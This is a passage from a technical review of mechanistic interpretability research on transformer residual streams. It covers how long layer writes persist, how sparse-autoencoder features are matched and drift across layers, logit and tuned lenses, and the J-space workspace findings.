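Oskin's added vectors also differ from the model's own writes. Later components may have learned to remove the model's writes, as with the erased head's output in GELU-4L, but they would not have learned to remove a random direction. The survival of a random direction is therefore weak evidence of how long an ordinary write lasts.

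### Writes that have served their purpose

A write can also stay in the stream after the last component that reads it. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort lists of numbers. They ran a removal test on 17 models that needed both attention layers.

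Gatmiry and colleagues let the first MLP block read the first attention head's output, then subtracted that output from the residual stream so that the second layer and the unembedding never received it directly. In each of the 17 models, at least 98.5 per cent of predictions stayed the same, and the average was 99.9 per cent. The MLP block had therefore passed on nearly all the information the predictions depended on from the head's output.

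The MLP block's own write lasted longer. Gatmiry and colleagues left it in the residual stream for the second layer, then subtracted it just before the unembedding. In 12 models at least 91 per cent of predictions stayed the same, but in the other five only 2 to 47 per cent did. Those five models still depended on the write at the unembedding, so even networks trained on the same task differ in how long they use a write.

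The unmodified models did not delete these writes, so this is not memory management. The result may also depend on depth, because a two-layer model has few places to read an old write. In Zhu and colleagues' deeper models, most layers still relied on some of the earliest writes.

### Matching dictionaries from different layers

It is harder to test whether a feature keeps its direction, because nobody has a list of a model's features. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder at each layer, then look for entries in two layers' dictionaries that seem to represent the same thing.

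Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features between layers of the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B without running any text through it. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every feature in one layer's dictionary with exactly one feature in the next layer's, choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between matched vectors. If all the vectors have length 1, this is the same as maximising the sum of the cosines between matched vectors.

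The stream's magnitude grows with depth, and so do the activation thresholds of these autoencoders. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each decoder direction by its feature's threshold before comparing the vectors, and adjust the encoder so that the autoencoder's output stays the same. This improved the matches, but it makes the distance between two vectors depend on their lengths as well as their directions. Suppose two features have the same direction v and thresholds of 2 and 3. The vectors 2v and 3v have a squared distance of 1, the same as two features that both have a threshold of 2 but whose directions have a cosine of 0.875. A small distance is therefore evidence that the direction stayed the same, but a larger one doesn't prove that it changed, because the thresholds may differ.

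A language model checked the matches by comparing written descriptions of the paired features along 100 chains, each spanning 16 layers. It judged almost none of the pairs in the early layers to have the same meaning, but the share began to rise after layer 10. Matched features in the early layers still tended to be active together to some extent, so the descriptions may understate how many features persist. Balagansky and colleagues attribute the poor early matches mainly to the autoencoders, because the number of active features varies greatly between the early layers' dictionaries.

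*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) reports similarity scores for example pairs of features from adjacent layers. A feature for the phone brand HTC scored 0.579 with one for computer brands and components. A feature for "cantonment" scored 0.458 with one for "Cantonese", and a feature for the basketball player Carmelo Anthony scored 0.308 with one for geographical locations. Two features with a moderate score can therefore represent narrower and broader versions of a concept, similarly spelled words, or concepts with no obvious relationship.

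### Where does a feature come from?

Pairing features one to one gives every feature a partner, even one the model has only just computed. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) avoids this by working backwards. For each feature after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, it searches the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output for the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it.

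| Match in the earlier stream | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Carried over and modified |
| Low | High | Newly created |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

They then checked which of these predecessors were active on real text. In layers 0 to 5, many features had no active predecessor. From about layer 16, a growing share came only from the earlier stream, and after layer 18, the share that came only from the MLP block fell. So later layers seem to carry over more features and create fewer, which agrees with the rise in good matches that Balagansky and colleagues found in the second half of the network.

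Laptev and colleagues also tested for a causal link by subtracting the predecessor's contribution from the stream or from the sublayer's output. Removing the closest match switched off the later feature much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. The cosine therefore identifies useful predecessors. When a feature had several active predecessors, removing one had less effect, as we would expect if the layer had modified an existing feature.

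These matches link adjacent layers only. Laptev and colleagues found direct matching over long distances difficult, so they joined short links into chains from the first layer to the last. But a chain of close matches can end in a very different direction from the one it started in. If each link has a cosine of 0.9 and the changes are unrelated, the average cosine between the first and last directions after ten links is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A chain that follows a concept through the network therefore doesn't show that the concept kept its direction.

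### One dictionary for several layers

In 2024, Lawson and colleagues introduced a single autoencoder trained on the stream vectors of every layer, which removes the need to match features between layers. A feature that keeps its direction should then activate the same dictionary entry at each layer where the model represents it. But they found that, for a given token, an entry was often active at only one layer, and that this layer varied from token to token.

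Short-lived features would produce this pattern, but so would features whose directions change from layer to layer. If a feature's direction turned by 30 degrees per layer in one plane, its cosine with the entry would be 0.87 one layer away, 0.5 two away and 0 three away. The entry could then stop activating while the feature persisted.

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in the same year, allow for drift by giving each feature a separate direction at each layer but one activation for all layers. The cosine between a feature's directions at two layers measures its drift directly. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes crosscoders as a way to track features between layers, and notes that separate autoencoders for each layer take a lot of compute and often learn redundant features.

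Laptev and colleagues point out that a crosscoder's design guarantees features that persist across layers, so researchers who use one assume part of what they want to find out. If one feature at layer 5 always causes another at layer 10, a crosscoder can store both as a single feature with two directions. The feature would then seem to have drifted, when the model had actually computed a new one. Cross-layer transcoders have the same weakness.

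### Features built from other features

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how many causal links between layers a search by cosine similarity would miss. They looked for triples of features, with one in the stream before an MLP block, one in the block's output, and one in the stream after the block. They removed the MLP feature's contribution and counted the effect as strong if the last feature changed by at least two standard deviations.

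Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, 38,125 triples had strong effects. In 88.0 per cent of them, neither the earlier stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting feature. With a threshold of 0.4, the share was 62.1 per cent. In Gemma-3-4B, where only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples were tested, the shares were 53.6 per cent at 0.7 and 18.9 per cent at 0.4.

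High cosines, when they occurred, predicted strong effects. In Pythia, the effect was strong in 70.2 per cent of triples where the MLP feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the result, compared with 14.5 per cent of all triples. Searching by cosine finds direct writes well but misses features that arise when several contributions combine.

The 88 per cent is not an estimate of how many features drift, because a triple counts only if removing an MLP feature changes the result, which excludes features that the stream only carries along. One feature can also appear in many triples. Since Droste and colleagues removed only the MLP feature in this test, a low cosine between the two stream features doesn't show that one turned into the other. The study adds to the 2024 work by providing evidence that a feature without a close match at the previous layer often has an identifiable cause in that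 layer.

### What can distort a match

Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can learn different dictionaries, so a poor match between layers may not be due to drift. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match in an autoencoder trained from another random seed. At layer 6 of the image model DINOv2, 208 of 512 strong matches failed this test. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs passed, so the test is not too easy.

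About 59 per cent of strong matches passed the test even though the layer stayed the same. The same pass rate between two adjacent layers would therefore not be evidence of drift. Studies that match features between layers need this baseline, which may differ for language models.

Features can also split or merge. Suppose one layer has a single feature for "colour word" and the next has separate features for warm and cool colours, along two orthogonal directions whose sum points along the old one. Each new feature has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with the old feature. If the old feature split into four orthogonal directions of equal length, each cosine would be 0.5, although the old direction would still lie exactly in their span. Pairing features one to one would match the old feature with only one of its parts and match the other parts with unrelated features.

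Splitting does not seem to explain most of the failures between random seeds. At layer 11 of DINOv2, the closest single match passed the test in 1,790 cases, while a replacement built from several features passed in 1,795 or 1,852, depending on how it was built. Combining features could help more between two layers, because the model may divide a concept from one layer to the next.

A direction shared by many features makes unrelated ones look similar. Stream vectors have a large mean, and dictionary directions can pick up part of it. If half of each direction's squared length lies along the mean and the other halves are unrelated, any two features have a cosine of 0.5. Among 16,000 random directions at Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304, the one closest to a given feature would have a cosine of only about 0.08. Subtracting the mean, or comparing matched features with random pairs of real features,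 would show how much of a high cosine is due to shared directions.

Outlier coordinates can inflate cosines in the same way. Oskin's survival measurements largely avoid this because they use differences between two runs, so constant parts cancel. When Oskin left out the ten coordinates that changed most, the comparison between a write and its turned image changed by at most 0.012.

### How directions turn from layer to layer

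Drift would be easier to handle if all features rotated together. Oskin (2026) looked for such a shared rotation in models of GPT-2 small's size in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*. For each pair of adjacent layers, he calculated one rotation from ordinary stream vectors, without using the concept directions he wanted to predict. He then tested how well the rotation mapped those directions to the next layer.

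The rotation explained 93 per cent of the variance in the next layer's directions, compared with 76 per cent for leaving them unchanged. The concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer, which is consistent with the 76 per cent figure. Leaving a unit vector in place when it should turn by 29 degrees gives a squared error of 2(1 − cos 29°) ≈ 0.25, which would leave 75 per cent explained. A rotation fitted on some inputs kept 98 to 99 per cent of its accuracy on others, so it hardly depended on the text.

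The stream can turn a signal in this way even though layers only add to it. Suppose a layer responds to the signal (1, 0) by adding (0, 0.55). The result, (1, 0.55), lies 29 degrees from the original direction, but a component that reads the first coordinate still gets 1. If the next layer turns the new vector by the same rule, it adds (−0.30, 0.55), and the first coordinate falls to 0.70. After a third layer, it is 0.09. The first coordinate shrinks because later layers respond to what earlier layers added as well as to the original signal.

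This turning may serve no purpose. If a layer's response to the stream is approximately Ax for a matrix A, the turning comes only from the antisymmetric part of A, which changes sign when A is transposed. That part was nearly as large as in a random matrix (0.68 against 0.71 on Oskin's measure). A layer's read and write matrices are independent, so nothing forces their product to be symmetric.

We can compare the 29 degrees with how far the vectors Oskin added before layer 3 turned in the survival experiment. If the turns at different layers are unrelated, the average cosine after n layers is (cos 29°)ⁿ. If they all lie in one plane, the angles add up.

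| Layers after the write | Measured cosine | Unrelated turns of 29° | Turns in one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

The measured values are close to those for unrelated turns and rule out steady turning in one plane. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since the comparison is between added vectors and concept directions. In Oskin's analysis, the turn plays a smaller role. Three layers after the write, the change had a cosine of 0.70 with the added vector but only 0.60 with that vector turned along with the stream. After he removed the added vector, the turn accounted for just 0.065. Most of the rest was a response that none of his fitted maps predicted.

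The size of the turn also depends on what is measured. After the first layer, the stream vectors turned by 10 to 18 degrees per layer, while the directions that represent individual tokens to the MLP blocks turned by a median of 56 degrees. The stream vectors turned by 81 degrees between layers 0 and 1, so any claim that features keep their directions is weakest there.

### What the tuned lens shows

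The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) is often taken as evidence of drift. It builds on the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream at a middle layer as if that layer were the last, but this often fails. In the model that *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) examines, layers 0 to 6 decode to the input token and layers 21 to 26 to the next token, but the layers in between decode to nothing recognisable.

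The tuned lens first passes the stream vector x through a matrix A(l) and a constant b(l), both learned separately for layer l:

logits = unembedding of A(l)x + b(l).

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) until the result resembles the model's final prediction. If all the relevant information were already in the directions that the unembedding reads, A(l) could be the identity matrix. Each layer needs a different translator, which shows that some of this information is in other directions.

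That is weaker than showing that a feature drifted. In the four-dimensional example, a later neuron copied a signal from (0, 0, 1, 1) to (1, −1, 0, 0). If the unembedding reads only the second direction, a translator trained on the stream before the copy would learn to map the first direction to the second, even though the original signal stays where it was. Oskin notes that a decoder of the stream can't tell whether the model rotated old content or wrote new content either, because the final state is the same in both cases.

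Oskin therefore fitted the best rotation between the stream at layers 8 and 11. This rotation captured only 38 per cent of the change, and 64 per cent of the later state was orthogonal to any rotation of the earlier one. To check the method, he inserted a known rotation, and the method recovered all of it. In this model, the shift towards the unembedding's directions comes more from new writes than from rotation.

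### Do directions still work at another layer?

One test is to take a direction from one layer and use it at another. Oskin took the read direction of a trained neuron in layer 10, adjusted it for normalisation, and added it to the stream at layer 8. In one case this raised the neuron's activation by 24 standard deviations and moved the word the neuron promotes, "around", from rank 1,116 to rank 32 in the predictions. Across twelve neurons, 86 per cent of such effects passed through the chosen neuron.

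A direction can therefore work unchanged two layers earlier. Directions that Oskin estimated from the neurons' activations instead of their weights did worse, with only 55 per cent of the effect passing through the neuron. A transfer may therefore fail because the direction was poorly estimated and not because it drifted.

Interpretations carry over less well from one layer to another. Oskin used the unembedding's directions to describe what a component in the middle of the network writes, and the directions of a later layer to describe what a component there reads. The two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02. When he used the later layer's directions for both, the correlation was 0.28. The components were connected in both cases, but describing them with different sets of directions hid the connection.

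Steering provides indirect evidence. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) added vectors at several layers at once to reduce behaviours such as toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built each layer's vector from sparse autoencoder features, keeping only features that were active together and had similar directions from one of these layers to the next. In Gemma these layers were six apart, so at least some related features stay usefully aligned over that distance.

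Dropping or reversing the requirement for similar directions made the text much less fluent for the hardest behaviours. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that vectors for the same concept can interfere with one another if their directions differ between layers. But the requirement also changes which features the method selects, so the less fluent versions may have used worse features. The method also gives each layer its own vector, so the results don't show whether one vector would work at every layer.

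A cleaner experiment would train a probe at one layer and apply it at every later layer in three forms: unchanged, rotated by the shared rotation, and retrained. If the unchanged probe fails but the rotated one works, the feature's direction has rotated with the rest of the stream. If only the retrained probe works, the direction has changed differently from the rest of the stream, or the model has computed the feature again. Repeating the comparison with a steering vector would also show whether later components still use the direction.

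## Is the stream a workspace or a running prediction?

An alternative to the shared-channel reading is that the stream holds a guess at the next token at every depth, and each layer slightly improves that guess. Both readings are consistent with the unrolled sum, so under either one the final logits have one term per write. They differ on what the stream holds halfway through the network.

In the strong version of the refinement reading, a middle-layer vector is little more than a draft of the final vector. In the weak version, it also contains other information, and a shared channel could carry both.

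| Question | Strong refinement | Shared channel |
|---|---|---|
| What does the unembedding give at a middle layer? | A plausible next token | A plausible token, an unrelated one or nothing recognisable |
| Does information that is irrelevant to the next token survive? | Hardly | Yes, if a later component reads it |
| Along which directions do middle layers write? | Those the unembedding reads | Those any later component reads |
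| What happens if an intermediate result changes? | The current guess changes | It depends on which components read the result |

### Early guesses in the logit lens

The main evidence for refinement comes from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats a middle layer as if it were the last:

guess at layer l = softmax(W_U · norm(x(l))),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the first layers give nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and later layers give better ones. By the middle of the network, the token that the model finally favours is often already near the top of the ranking. The input token loses first place after a single layer, although it often stays among the top few thousand of about 50,000 tokens.

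Training usually penalises the sum of squared weights, which favours models that work gradually. As a rough illustration, suppose the stream has to change by 1 along some direction. The penalty is 1² = 1 if one layer makes the whole change, but only 4 · (1/4)² = 1/4 if four layers each make a quarter of it.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain logit lens is unreliable for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo, whereas the tuned lens gives predictions that converge smoothly towards the final one. But the tuned lens's translators learn anything that helps to predict the final output, so a vector that represents "France" might decode to "Paris" only because the two often appear together, before any component has computed the capital.

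Adding vectors is also enough to make the stream converge toward its final value. Suppose L layers write vectors of equal length, all orthogonal to one another, so that no layer improves on an earlier one. Ignoring the embedding, the stream after l layers has a cosine similarity of √(l/L) with the final stream, which is 0.5 after a quarter of the layers, 0.71 after half and 0.87 after three quarters.

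### One direction with 88 per cent of the variance

An informal experiment has the same weakness. A researcher applied PCA to the stream vectors from all layers for a single prediction. One direction explained about 88 per cent of the variance, and in about 77 per cent of cases it decoded to the model's final prediction.

Suppose a stream starts at (0, 0), receives the write (1, 0) and then receives (0, 1). Its three states are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The direction (1, 1) explains 75 per cent of their variance and is the direction of the final state, even though the second write is unrelated to the first. With 12 mutually orthogonal writes of equal length, the leading direction explains 61 per cent of the variance and has a cosine of 0.93 with the sum of the writes.

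Longer late writes are common in real models and raise the share further. In the small example, doubling the second write raises the share from 75 to 86 per cent. The final state decodes to the final prediction by definition, so a direction close to it usually will too. A few outlier coordinates could also account for much of the variance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that middle layers hold drafts of the answer.

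### Information that is not a guess

Several known channels carry information other than a prediction of the next token. Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small send the position of a name, and previous-token heads send the identity of the preceding token. In Llama-3-8B, a small subspace encodes the task that a prompt's examples define.

The logit lens itself gives a hint of such storage. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 has to copy "plasma" the second time, and the word reaches the top of the readout only in the very last layers. At its first occurrence, "plasma" stays unusually high in the ranking through many layers. Predicting what follows "plasma" doesn't require preserving the word, but copying it with a later attention head does.

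Oskin states that new writes bring the stream into the token frame (the directions the unembedding reads) only in the last few layers. The bottom two layers erase the input token from the token frame and store it along other directions.

In Oskin's main model, eight components at a position are enough to produce the prediction there. When he kept those eight, set all the others at that position to zero and let the eight recompute their outputs, the model still chose the same token. Eight randomly chosen components never reproduced the token in 115 predictions. Most writes at a position are therefore not needed for the prediction made there, although the other positions kept all their components in this test.

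The late arrival is compatible with the sensible guesses that the logit lens finds halfway through GPT-2 XL, because the lens ranks tokens, and a token can rank first while accounting for very little of the stream vector. In a stream 1,600 dimensions wide, if the directions of 50,000 tokens were random, the largest cosine between any of them and a stream vector would be about 0.11. A token with a cosine of 0.15 would then rank first, but it would account for only about 2 per cent of the vector's squared length, and the other 98 per cent could hold other information.

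### Finding the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of the stream that determines what a model could say, either now or later in the text. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer l, they calculated

J(l) = the average of ∂x(L, t′) / ∂x(l, t),

where x(L, t′) is the final stream at position t′ and x(l, t) is the stream at layer l and position t. The average runs over 1,000 prompts, over positions t, and over every t′ from t onwards. It describes how a small change in the stream typically affects the final layer at this token and later ones.

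Applying J(l) to the stream before the unembedding gives the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If J(l) is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Each row of W_U J(l) is a direction in the stream that corresponds to one token, called that token's J-lens vector. On average over many texts, moving the stream along the vector for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider" at some point.

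The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all non-negative combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space is not a subspace, because the sum of two members can require 50 J-lens vectors.

The J-space is a small part of the stream. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at one token, and they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would explain. Many of these vectors correspond to related words. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present in the J-space at a time, counting all the layers where it is active.

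### Changing what the J-space holds

Gurnee and colleagues replaced one concept with another by swapping the stream's coordinates along the two concepts' J-lens vectors, leaving everything orthogonal to those vectors unchanged. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), the stream (5, 1, 4, 2) would become (1, 5, 4, 2). The results in the table are for Sonnet 4.5.

| Intervention | Result |
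|---|---|
| Swap "spider" for "ant" when asking how many legs the web-spinning animal has | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Swap the unstated intermediate step in 50 two-step questions | The matching new answer comes first in 70% of trials |
| Swap countries, months, animals or numbers across 16 kinds of question | 76 of 192 trials succeed, or 101 at double strength |
| Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model names French as the language but continues the passage in Spanish |
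| Remove the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token across a wide band of layers | Accuracy on two-step questions falls to near zero, while ordinary text prediction suffers much less |

The third row is the most directly relevant to shared communication. The same swap from "France" to "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, so components with different functions read the same direction. One qualification to the last row is that Gurnee and colleagues did not remove the vectors of the model's ten most likely next tokens, so they left its current prediction largely intact.

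They also tested whether the rest of the stream could serve the same function. They built a direction for each intermediate concept from average activations and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space coordinates fixed.

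The weights support the same conclusion. In the middle layers, the next MLP block's output is about ten times larger for J-lens vectors than for random directions. Some attention heads also copy J-lens vectors to other positions particularly well. Deleting the best 1 per cent of these heads left 67 per cent of the top 25 J-lens tokens in place at the worst-affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when random heads were deleted. The model's top next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads.

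### Intermediate results and later words

For the expression (4 + 17) · 2 + 7, the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 ranks 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and finally 49. The strong refinement reading doesn't explain this sequence well, since 21 and 42 are intermediate results in the calculation and poor predictions of the answer.

Many of the other findings could fit a broader refinement reading, in which the J-space is a running prediction of the whole continuation instead of just the next token. Gurnee and colleagues chose J-lens vectors for their effect on present and future words, so everything the lens detects is by construction something the model might output.

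Even this version does not describe the whole stream. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed-width lines, it breaks the lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet no line lengths appear in the J-lens readout, and swapping the corresponding vectors does not move the line breaks. When the model is asked for the line length, numbers appear in the readout and the same swap changes the answer. The model evidently stores the count outside the J-space and brings it in when it has to state the number.

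### Objections to the workspace comparison

Gurnee and colleagues take the term "global workspace" from neuroscience, where it refers to a limited-capacity store through which specialised brain processes share information. They claim that the J-space has several of the same functions, but not that a transformer has the brain's architecture.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* at Anthropic's invitation. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory of a global workspace, see close parallels, but they note that a transformer largely lacks the recurrent loops that sustain activity in the brain. They also consider all-or-nothing entry into the J-space not yet fully demonstrated. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, izaktait rejects the comparison outright because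 no layer can send information back to an earlier one. The shared-channel reading doesn't require such feedback, since it concerns only what later layers receive.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are unusually accessible to the rest of the model. They are less sure that these form one unified system, because separate mechanisms could each make some representations accessible. They also point out that the J-lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects inside the model too. That weakens the evidence from the MLP blocks, but it does not explain why one swap appropriately changes the answers to several questions.

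*Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* relays two objections by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. The first is that the definition drops most requirements for a global workspace except those that naturally accompany the ability to report something. The second is that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. This second objection also matters for whether the stream is a workspace or a running prediction, because it means many intermediate concepts lie near the directions for saying the corresponding words.

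Nanda, who prefers the term "working memory", offers an explanation for this. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" at "Jordan", before the later words determine which fact is needed. Many components may write or read this concept, so they need a common direction for it. Because the model sometimes goes on to output "basketball", training could gradually align that direction with the one that produces the word.

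Nanda and two collaborators reproduced the main findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but not the results on arithmetic or planning rhymes. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are linearly related. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model computes the answer from the intermediate concept.

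### A guess that later components read

The guesses at middle layers are sensible and converge smoothly, which is compatible with both readings. Intermediate results such as 21 count against strong refinement, as does information that affects behaviour without appearing among likely words. Weak refinement remains plausible, because the stream can hold a guess alongside other information.

The balance between workspace and running prediction seems to change with depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds lasting, abstract content from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens gave "orange" over a range of middle layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. The last layers fit the running-prediction reading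 much better than the middle ones, as in Oskin's account of the token frame. The point of change probably varies between models, since the logit lens gives reasonable guesses much earlier in GPT-2 XL.

Refining a prediction can also be one use of the shared channel. In GPT-2 small, for example, the copy-suppressing head 10.7 reads the current prediction as a message from earlier components.

Researchers could measure how common this is by removing the current guess from a middle layer and recording what every later component writes. If later layers only add to the guess, their writes should stay the same apart from the effect of normalisation. If they refine it, their writes should change in ways that depend on which guess was removed.
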